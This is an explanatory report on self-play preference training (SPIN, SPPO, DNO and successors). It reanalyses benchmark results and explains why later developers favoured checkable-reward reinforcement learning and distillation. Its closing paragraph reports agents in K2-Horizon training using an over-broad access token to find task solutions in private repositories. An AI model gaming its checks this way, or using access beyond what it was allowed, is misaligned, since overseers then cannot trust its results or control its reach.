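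The version of the evaluation software can affect scores more than the training does. In the original SPIN experiment, the starting model scored 60.92 on MMLU, but in two later re-runs it scored 56.90. That difference is four times the change that SPIN training produced on MMLU. The scores for HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA agree to within 0.1 points, so the difference probably comes from how the software presents the MMLU questions and not from a different model.

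Chance affects these scores less than those on the small judged tests. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty.

### SPIN's gains and two re-runs

SPIN's leaderboard gain of 5.02 points came mostly from two tests.

| Test | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | DPO, same start |
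|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 33.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 55.19 |
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 63.65 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 84.44 |
| WinoGrande | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 72.61 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 58.52 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 61.31 |

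SPIN raised scores by 12.2 points on GSM8K and 11.2 on TruthfulQA, and these two gains account for 3.9 points of the 5.0-point increase in the average score. Scores on MMLU and WinoGrande ended slightly lower. DPO matched SPIN on TruthfulQA but gained only about half as much on GSM8K.

Two papers that propose rival methods re-ran SPIN for five iterations. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes a successor called T-SPIN, and the other paper proposes SPACE. Both started from the same Zephyr model as the original and, separately, from the base model Mistral-7B. Both added IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The T-SPIN experiments also included MATH, a set of competition problems.

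| Starting model and experiment | Test | Start | Iter. 0 | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, T-SPIN experiments | GSM8K | 25.9 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 35.5 |
| | MATH | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| | MMLU | 56.9 | 56.3 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 53.6 |
| | IFEval | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Zephyr, SPACE experiments | GSM8K | 25.9 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 31.7 |
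| | MMLU | 56.9 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| | IFEval | 2.8 | 9.2 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN experiments | GSM8K | 37.7 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 37.2 |
| | MATH | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| | MMLU | 57.9 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| | IFEval | 23.6 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 18.3 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE experiments | GSM8K | 37.7 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 34.7 |
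| | MMLU | 57.9 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| | IFEval | 23.6 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

The two Zephyr series are not independent. Their iteration 2 scores match to the second decimal on all eight tests they share, which would not happen with two separate training runs. Their scores at other iterations differ.

Starting from Zephyr, SPIN again raised the GSM8K score, by up to 10.8 points, but the score then fell, whereas in the original experiment it had kept rising to the end. The average over all ten tests also peaked at iteration 2 in both Zephyr series. Starting from Mistral-7B, SPIN achieved little. In the T-SPIN experiments, the average fell from 42.51 to 42.32 over the whole run, and in the SPACE experiments, the GSM8K score ended three points lower than it started.

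*Triplets Better Than Pairs* traces the late decline to SPIN's loss. When the policy's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ regardless of the policy, so it gives no training signal. T-SPIN adds a third answer, written by the starting model, and trains the policy to prefer its recent answers to that one. On Zephyr, this kept the GSM8K score close to 40.7 from iterations 1 to 4. Without this comparison, the score went from 36.2 to 29.9, then to 39.0, 41.7 and 38.1.

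The original training schedule suggests a simpler cause. It cut the learning rate to a fifth for iterations 2 and 3. In the last iteration it also raised $\lambda$, the coefficient in SPIN's loss, from 0.1 to 5, and a higher $\lambda$ holds the policy closer to its predecessor. Late rounds could therefore do much less harm than in a re-run that keeps taking full-sized steps.

In these re-runs, SPIN's arithmetic gain looks like a recovery of something the base model could already do. Zephyr, the starting model, is Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat. In the same test set-up, Mistral-7B scored 37.7 on GSM8K and Zephyr scored 25.9, so fine-tuning on dialogues had apparently lowered the score by about 12 points. SPIN's best score from Zephyr was 36.6, slightly below the base model's. IFEval scores also fell and then recovered, from 23.6 for Mistral-7B to 2.8 for Zephyr and back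 to 22.9 after SPIN in the T-SPIN experiments.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced the same recovery. In the T-SPIN experiments, further training Zephyr on the full UltraChat200k collection raised its GSM8K score to 42.3, above every SPIN checkpoint, though that run used four times as many dataset answers as SPIN did. In the original SPIN experiment, however, another pass over UltraChat200k lowered the score slightly, from 26.76 to 25.85. These results conflict, so it is unclear whether SPIN beats further supervised training on this test.

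### How DNO's average rose while arithmetic fell

Rosset and colleagues report that the leaderboard average rose in every DNO iteration, from 65.2 to 67.5, although scores on some individual tests fell. The table's SPIN column shows their variant of SPIN, which always prefers GPT-4-Turbo's answer. Each test's contribution to the average is its change under DNO divided by six.

| Test | Orca-2.5, start | Two more supervised epochs | SPIN variant | DNO | Change under DNO | Contribution to average |
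|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48.9 | 50.6 | 60.1 | 60.6 | +11.7 | +1.95 |
| ARC | 60.9 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 67.2 | +6.3 | +1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 82.6 | 86.2 | 85.2 | +3.4 | +0.57 |
| WinoGrande | 73.8 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 75.3 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| MMLU | 61.4 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.2 | +0.8 | +0.13 |
| GSM8K | 63.5 | 64.1 | 44.8 | 54.2 | −9.3 | −1.55 |

The contributions add up to 2.4 points instead of 2.3 because the six starting scores average 65.05, slightly less than the printed 65.2. The gain on TruthfulQA is larger than the loss on GSM8K. Without TruthfulQA, the average of the other five tests rises by 0.5 points, and without GSM8K it rises by 4.7. Whether DNO looks harmless or very beneficial on this leaderboard therefore depends on which tests the leaderboard's designers included.

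The GSM8K score had already dropped to 57.2 after the first iteration, and it fell further to 56.2 after the second and 54.2 after the third. Two more epochs of supervised training had raised the original score slightly, to 64.1, so further training alone does not explain the drop.

The SPIN variant lost twice as much, 18.7 points, but its average still rose by one point. Its winning answers all came from GPT-4-Turbo, which was far better at arithmetic than a seven-billion-parameter model, so the quality of those answers is unlikely to explain the loss. More plausibly, the policy may have learned to avoid sound solutions because training always marked its own answers as losers, or it may have picked up GPT-4-Turbo's way of setting out an answer, which differs from the terse format of the worked examples.

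Rosset and colleagues mention the gains on ARC and HellaSwag and caution that choosing an option by its probability differs from how they train their models. That caution applies to the five multiple-choice tests, where scores all improved. Scores fell on the one test that uses written answers, and they do not discuss that result.

### SPPO kept the arithmetic that iterative DPO lost

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with competing methods using the same starting model, oracle and prompts, so their results separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data better than any comparison between papers.

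| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 41.93 | 66.85 | 63.65 | 84.89 | 77.98 | 59.15 | 65.74 |
| Mistral, SPPO, iteration 1 | 43.82 | 69.40 | 65.02 | 85.11 | 77.82 | 58.84 | 66.67 |
| Mistral, SPPO, iteration 2 | 44.35 | 69.55 | 65.53 | 85.29 | 77.03 | 58.72 | 66.75 |
| Mistral, SPPO, iteration 3 | 42.68 | 69.97 | 65.36 | 85.16 | 76.80 | 58.45 | 66.40 |
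| Mistral, iterative DPO, iteration 3 | 32.30 | 67.89 | 65.19 | 85.49 | 77.27 | 59.00 | 64.52 |
| Mistral, IPO, iteration 3 | 37.45 | 67.12 | 62.97 | 83.69 | 77.51 | 59.57 | 64.72 |
| Mistral, Snorkel's iterative DPO | 36.77 | 70.86 | 66.04 | 85.64 | 77.74 | 60.83 | 66.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.89 | 51.65 | 62.29 | 78.73 | 76.09 | 65.59 | 68.37 |
| Llama-3, SPPO, iteration 3 | 74.91 | 58.04 | 65.19 | 80.86 | 77.11 | 65.60 | 70.29 |

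On Mistral, SPPO's average peaked at the second iteration and ended 0.66 points above where it started. Wu and colleagues attribute the late decline to an "alignment tax", the idea that training a model on preferences weakens some of its general abilities. The decline is only 0.35 points, and most of it comes from a 1.7-point drop on GSM8K, which is about one standard error of the difference between two such scores.

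On GSM8K, SPPO finished slightly above the starting model, while iterative DPO lost 9.6 points, most of them in the third iteration, and IPO lost 4.5. This is the best evidence that SPPO is better than iterative DPO in some way, because no judge was involved. SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model was 5.9 points on GSM8K, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 it was small enough to be due to chance. However, a single well-tuned DPO run that matched SPPO's final GSM8K score would remove that advantage, and iterative DPO did not lower arithmetic scores on other starting models.

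Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score rose by 1.92 points, of which TruthfulQA accounted for 1.07 (56%), ARC for 0.48 and HellaSwag for 0.36. Its MMLU score did not change, and its GSM8K score fell by one point, which is within the range of chance. Over the same three iterations, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by almost 16 points, but these tests show almost no improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

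### Later comparisons on Llama and Gemma

The INPO experiments compared three methods, each starting from a supervised Llama-3-8B model. They used six tests, only some of which are also on the leaderboard. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Supervised model | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.2 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| GPQA | 30.2 | 29.8 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
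| MMLU | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| GSM8K | 73.4 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| Average | 55.5 | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.0 |

Here all three methods raised GSM8K scores by seven to eight points, so preference training on general prompts does not necessarily damage arithmetic. The INPO paper suggests that this kind of training draws out knowledge the model already has, and that a penalty for moving away from the reference model protects that knowledge. The gains fit the first suggestion, but the second is a weak explanation for them because SPPO did just as well without such a penalty.

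INPO's average is 1.2 points above iterative DPO's, and the whole lead comes from IFEval and TruthfulQA. INPO is marginally behind on mathematics and science. This table shows no sign that the game-based methods produce models that reason better.

More recent experiments for MNPO (multiplayer Nash preference optimization), which trains a policy against several earlier versions of itself, compared it with older methods. All methods started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a finished chat model from Google. Of the older methods, only SimPO, which drops the reference model from the loss, lost much on any test.

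| Test | Start | DPO | SimPO | SPPO | INPO | MNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.27 | 72.96 | 73.79 | 75.47 | 73.20 | 73.94 |
| GPQA | 28.28 | 29.29 | 32.32 | 26.26 | 27.78 | 33.33 |
| MMLU | 75.35 | 75.77 | 76.79 | 75.37 | 74.79 | 75.63 |
| ARC | 91.29 | 91.26 | 91.09 | 91.17 | 91.07 | 91.15 |
| HellaSwag | 80.30 | 80.37 | 78.90 | 80.10 | 80.22 | 80.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 70.75 | 71.24 | 63.40 | 71.48 | 71.24 | 70.26 |
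| WinoGrande | 73.72 | 73.88 | 72.93 | 73.48 | 73.48 | 73.09 |
| GSM8K | 81.96 | 82.03 | 82.56 | 82.11 | 82.94 | 82.64 |
| Minerva-Math | 44.12 | 45.96 | 43.38 | 47.43 | 46.32 | 44.85 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 60.37 | 59.76 | 57.32 | 59.76 | 59.15 | 61.59 |

For SPPO and INPO, nearly every change is small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K scores changed by at most one point. The largest gain in mathematics for either method was SPPO's 3.3 points on Minerva-Math, which amounts to nine more correct answers out of 272. SPPO's scores on the first seven tests average 70.48, slightly above the starting model's 70.28. The printed average for SPPO is 70.19, which would be a slight drop, but it doesn't match the seven scores.

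The MNPO paper presents its method as better at the hardest tasks, partly because only MNPO scored above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its score of 3.33% is one correct answer out of 30. On GPQA, MNPO answered ten more of the 198 questions correctly than the starting model did, a lead of about one standard error of the difference.

SPPO also changed Gemma's win rates only modestly. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the win rate rose 5.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and fell 1.1 on Arena-Hard. Gemma had already gone through extensive preference training, so another three rounds may have had little left to improve.

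### A loss of ability or a change of style?

The large drops on GSM8K, under DNO and under iterative DPO on Mistral, could mean that the models became worse at arithmetic. One reason to take this seriously is that the oracles, PairRM and GPT-4-Turbo, score answers by preference and don't check calculations the way reinforcement learning with checkable answers does, so they can rank a fluent solution with an error above a correct one.

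Small errors also add up on GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps. If a problem takes five steps and errors are independent, a score of 63.5% requires 91.3% accuracy per step, and a score of 54.2% requires 88.5%. A loss of less than three points per step would be enough to produce DNO's whole decline, and it might not show up on a multiple-choice test that needs only one judgment.

The other possibility is that the models still calculate as well as before but write their solutions in a way that the scoring script rejects. The Zephyr results make this plausible. Further supervised training on UltraChat200k raised Zephyr's GSM8K score by 16 points, although the model had already trained on those dialogues and they are general conversations. It probably did not learn that much mathematics from them, but it could easily have learned to follow the worked examples more closely or to finish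 its solutions. Zephyr's IFEval score of 2.8 also supports this explanation, since a model tuned for chat should not be far worse at following instructions than the base model it came from.

A change of style would also explain why the same method can raise GSM8K scores for one model and lower them for another. SPIN raised the score by 12 points when starting from Zephyr, while a variant of SPIN lowered it by 19 when starting from Orca-2.5. Iterative DPO lowered the score by 10 points on Mistral and raised it by 8 on Llama. If these methods steadily eroded reasoning, one would expect losses more often.

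Answer formatting probably accounts for a good part of SPIN's gain on Zephyr. For DNO and for iterative DPO on Mistral, the evidence is inconclusive. Newer versions of the evaluation software provide a second GSM8K score that accepts the last number in a solution wherever it appears. A wide gap between the two scores would indicate a formatting problem, but these experiments have only one score each.

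MMLU is less exposed to this problem because the model only has to favor the right option. Apart from one late SPIN checkpoint that lost 3.3 points, the self-play models above ended within about a point of their starting scores. Such small changes are expected from training that supplies few new facts, and they are evidence against a broad loss of knowledge.

The gains on TruthfulQA are as suspect as the losses on GSM8K. Overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA may have helped DNO and SPPO, but SPIN gained 11 points while training on UltraChat, so a large gain does not require overlap. TruthfulQA's correct options often deny a popular belief or decline to speculate, much as a careful chatbot would. A model trained toward such a chatbot's answers will assign those options higher probability, even if it is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

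## Have leading developers adopted these methods?

The table below lists post-training pipelines that leading developers have described since 2024. None includes SPIN, SPPO, DNO or another Nash-based method as a main stage. Most of the newer pipelines combine distillation, in which one model learns from another, with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers did adopt other parts of the self-play methods, such as training a model on its own freshly generated answers and using a model to grade them.

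### From preference pairs to checkable answers

The open recipes of 2024 still relied heavily on DPO. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each combining supervised fine-tuning with DPO on newly collected preferences. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO and then with three rounds of a variant that accounts for how much better the preferred response is. Both recipes were close to iterative DPO and were used on models with up to 405 billion parameters. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added a stage after DPO in its Tülu 3 recipe, which it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

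In that stage, the policy works on problems that a program can check, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. The update then makes successful answers more likely. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) contrasts two common ways of doing this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, compares several answers to the same problem. In the version used by the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ has the advantage

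$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the K2 Team discards the group.

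GRPO judges an answer against the policy's other answers, much as SPPO does. With a checker as the oracle and ties counted as half a win, the two even give the same signal. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's answers is correct. A correct answer then beats a random one with probability $1 - p/2$, and a wrong answer does so with probability $(1-p)/2$. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, both cases fit

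$$P(y \succ \pi \mid x) - \tfrac12 = \frac{r - p}{2}$$

The left side sets SPPO's target, and the right side is half the numerator of GRPO's advantage, with $p$ estimated from the group. A checker also can't produce cyclic preferences, because every correct answer beats every wrong one. The game formulation therefore adds nothing to an ordinary reward on problems that a checker can grade.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Ai2, 2025) reports the effects of this kind of training. Each pair of scores below compares a model after DPO with the same model after the added reinforcement learning stage.

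| OLMo 2 model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 59.0 to 68.3 | 9.5 to 9.1 | 40.6 to 42.7 |
| 7B | 82.6 to 85.1 | 27.9 to 29.1 | 55.9 to 56.5 |
| 13B | 82.3 to 87.4 | 38.3 to 39.5 | 62.0 to 63.4 |
| 32B | 85.7 to 87.6 | 44.1 to 42.8 | 68.8 to 68.8 |

Arithmetic improved at every size, while the AlpacaEval score barely moved. SPPO, by contrast, added 16 points to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2.0 score and none to its GSM8K score. Some of the arithmetic gain may again come from formatting, since the score also depends on whether the answer appears where the checker is set to read it.

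### Which methods the published pipelines use

Ai2 kept a DPO dataset for *Olmo 3* (2025) and extended its checkers from mathematics to other subjects and to precise instruction following. Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training but taught the smaller ones to imitate larger models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), imitation took a tenth of the GPU time of the four-stage process. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba using imitation again for a model that handles sound and images.

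Google trained Gemma 3 with both distillation and reinforcement learning, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The reinforcement learning builds on *BOND* (2024), which trains a policy to write answers like the best of several it has sampled. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach and adds a mode in which the model reasons before answering. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments for *Kimi K2* (2025), and on text and images together for *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

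In 2026 several developers trained a separate specialist for each field and then combined the specialists into one model. Kuaishou had five, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and DeepSeek had more than ten for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) came from nine, according to research notes on *Kimi K3* posted on Hugging Face. All three developers combined them through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. DeepSeek's loss is

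$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 also has multi-domain on-policy distillation in its title, as cited in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026).

| Model or report | Date | Main post-training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, three rounds of a DPO variant |
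| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | January 2025 | DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | March 2025 | Distillation, then reinforcement learning based on best-of-N distillation |
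| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | May 2025 | Four-stage process for large models, distillation for small ones |
| *Kimi K2* | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and self-critique |
| *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* | September 2025 | Distillation, partly on-policy, and rewards from model evaluators |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | DPO data, reinforcement learning based on GRPO |
| *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
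| *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | March 2026 | Specialists trained with reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | Reinforcement learning in a cascade, on-policy distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | Specialists trained with GRPO, on-policy distillation |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | July 2026 | Similar to Gemma 3, with a reasoning mode |
| *Kimi K3* | July 2026 | Specialists trained with reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation |
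| *K2-Horizon* | November 2026 | Specialists trained with a GRPO variant, merged weights, supervised fine-tuning |

### What the absence of self-play methods shows

The absence of these methods is most informative where a developer has described its pipeline in detail. DeepSeek names the algorithm for each stage of V4's post-training, and none is SPIN, SPPO, DNO or another Nash-based method. The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints for all six K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

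*K2-Horizon* does use preference pairs from the model's own output in one small step. Long training on agent tasks had left the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the K2 Team collected examples of this looping and ran a brief round of preference training against it. DNO's filter for repetitive answers has the same purpose. But the K2 Team used this step to fix a fault at the end of training, not to make the models more helpful.

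Google's account of Gemma 4 is too brief to show whether the model was trained with self-play preference methods. It refers readers to Gemma 3 for the general approach and doesn't specify the reward functions or the update rule, so readers might not be able to tell if the algorithm had changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not fully disclose how they train their strongest models. In July 2026 Moonshot acknowledged that *Kimi K3* trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so the top models are also the ones whose training is least open to inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI may use self-play preference training, may have tried and dropped it, or may never have tested it. Even detailed reports usually describe the method a developer settled on and omit many failed experiments.

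### Support in training libraries

Training libraries offer weaker evidence of use, because a library can support a method that no developer has used for a released model. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA toolkit that supports SPIN alongside PPO and DPO. It reports an MT-Bench score of 7.04 after one iteration of SPIN on the base model Mistral-7B, compared with 6.64 for the supervised Zephyr model. Measured against the paper's own supervised version of Zephyr, which scored 6.77, the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.27.

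Adding DPO to that supervised model raised its score to 7.60, though DPO had the advantage of GPT-4's preference labels. Shen and colleagues chose PPO for the 70-billion-parameter chat model they released as a demonstration.

The open-source library verl has a recipe named after SPIN, but it trains models differently. SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one. According to verl's *Recipe: Self-Play Fine-Tuning*, the policy instead generates several answers to a mathematics problem, a rule picks the better one, and a DPO loss updates the policy. The method is therefore online DPO with checkable answers. The example trains a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

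verl has also hosted a recipe for SPPO. Hugging Face's TRL library has offered a trainer for Nash-MD, an earlier method that seeks a Nash equilibrium policy. These tools make the methods easy to try, which makes their absence from the published pipelines harder to blame on missing code.

### What did spread

On-policy sampling is now standard. GRPO and on-policy distillation train a model on text it has just written, and they refresh that text much more often than SPPO or DNO. Each DNO iteration samples answers to a third of the prompts at once, then trains on them for the whole iteration. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team discarded any attempt that included text from a policy more than five versions old.

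PPO already sampled from the current policy when researchers first used it to train chatbots on human preferences, years before the self-play papers. So the use of this kind of sampling in later pipelines doesn't show that SPPO or DNO influenced them.

The closest relative of the game's update is in Gemma 3. Let $W(y)$ be the share of the policy's answers that a reward model scores below $y$. If ties are negligible, the best of $N$ samples follows the distribution

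$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) = N\,\pi(y \mid x)\,W(y)^{N-1}$$

Best-of-N distillation trains the policy toward the distribution of the highest-scoring of N sampled answers. This reweights each answer by a power of its win rate against the policy, whereas the Nash update uses an exponential of the win rate. But in best-of-N distillation a single reward score decides which answer wins, so the preferences can't form a cycle and there is a best answer to train toward.

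More developers also use models to grade outputs. Alibaba used Qwen3 to evaluate Qwen3-Omni's answers on general tasks. The K2 Team's specialist model for office work produced documents in a sandbox, and a language model checked the files against criteria for each task.

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek went further and replaced reward models that return only a number with the model being trained. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model judges its own answers by reasoning about them with a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments. Moonshot similarly had *Kimi K2* critique its own outputs and combined those judgments with checkable rewards.

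DeepSeek uses one network as both policy and judge. In self-play, one network instead acts as both players in a preference game, where each player writes an answer and an outside oracle with fixed preferences picks the winner. DeepSeek's policy has no opponent and is trained to earn a high score from a judge that changes as the policy does. The convergence theorems for SPPO and DNO assume fixed preferences, so they don't apply.

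Self-judging also creates a risk that a model with the wrong criteria for a good answer will write bad answers and then reward them. DeepSeek trains the judge with a small, varied set of human annotations, which provides some outside correction.

### Why the game did not spread

Developers rarely explain why they left a method out, so we have to infer their reasons from what they chose. For 2024, a good explanation is that self-play methods had only a small and uncertain advantage over iterative DPO. Meta and NVIDIA already ran repeated rounds of preference training, and switching to SPPO offered perhaps a few more points on AlpacaEval 2.0. This can't be the whole explanation, because later developers also moved away from DPO as the main stage of post-training.

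Cost is a poor explanation for any failure to adopt these methods. The DNO run by Tsai and colleagues took 140 to 180 GPU-hours in total on four GPUs. Each of its three iterations took three to four hours for sampling, about two hours for rating with parallel calls, and six to eight hours for training. The run also made 126,000 GPT-4o calls, roughly half to produce gold responses and half to rate answers.

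Large developers sample far more than DNO does. A DNO run generates about 320,000 answers from the policy. Three of the K2-Horizon specialists each used 2,048 attempts per batch, many of them long sequences of tool calls, so one specialist reaches DNO's total in about 156 batches. The tool-use specialist made 128 attempts at each task, compared with DNO's five.

The need for a stronger teacher matters more for DNO. A developer training its best general model may have no better model to write the gold responses. A smaller model usually has a teacher available, but distillation makes fuller use of that teacher. A preference pair records only which of two answers won, while DeepSeek's teachers supply probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position.

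By the same reasoning, SPIN is of little use to a developer that owns the teacher model. SPIN needs an adversarial game to imitate the source of its dataset because it has only sample answers from that source. A developer that owns the teacher can compute the teacher's probabilities and match them directly, as in on-policy distillation. SPIN remains useful mainly when the good answers come from people or from a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

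SPPO does not need a teacher. Its first experiments used a weak oracle, PairRM, and developers with a much stronger one could have used that instead. However, more accurate oracles have not reliably produced better SPPO models.

Developers may also have been reluctant to use these methods on large models because the main experiments used models of only seven to nine billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active per token), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (104 billion active). Nobody has shown that SPPO or DNO still helps at that scale. But the developers in the table also train models of one to nine billion parameters, where the evidence is directly relevant, and they chose distillation or checkable rewards for those too.

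The main reason for the limited adoption of these methods is the shift to tasks with checkable answers. From 2025 on, developers increasingly wanted models that solve mathematics problems, write software and operate tools. For these tasks, testing the result is more useful than asking which of two answers is preferred. Self-play training had also shown no consistent gains in reasoning, and when answers can be checked, the self-play game reduces to optimizing an ordinary reward.

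Responses to open-ended requests, such as writing or advice, still have to be judged for quality, so self-play methods could have competed there. Google used reward models trained on human feedback, and DeepSeek used rubrics. DeepSeek thus shared the self-play researchers' dissatisfaction with simple reward models, but it built a more capable grader rather than seek an equilibrium.

Over-optimization still occurs with checkable rewards, because a policy can exploit both tests and judges. During the training of K2-Horizon, an access token with overly broad permissions let agents find solutions to their tasks in the K2 Team's private code repositories.
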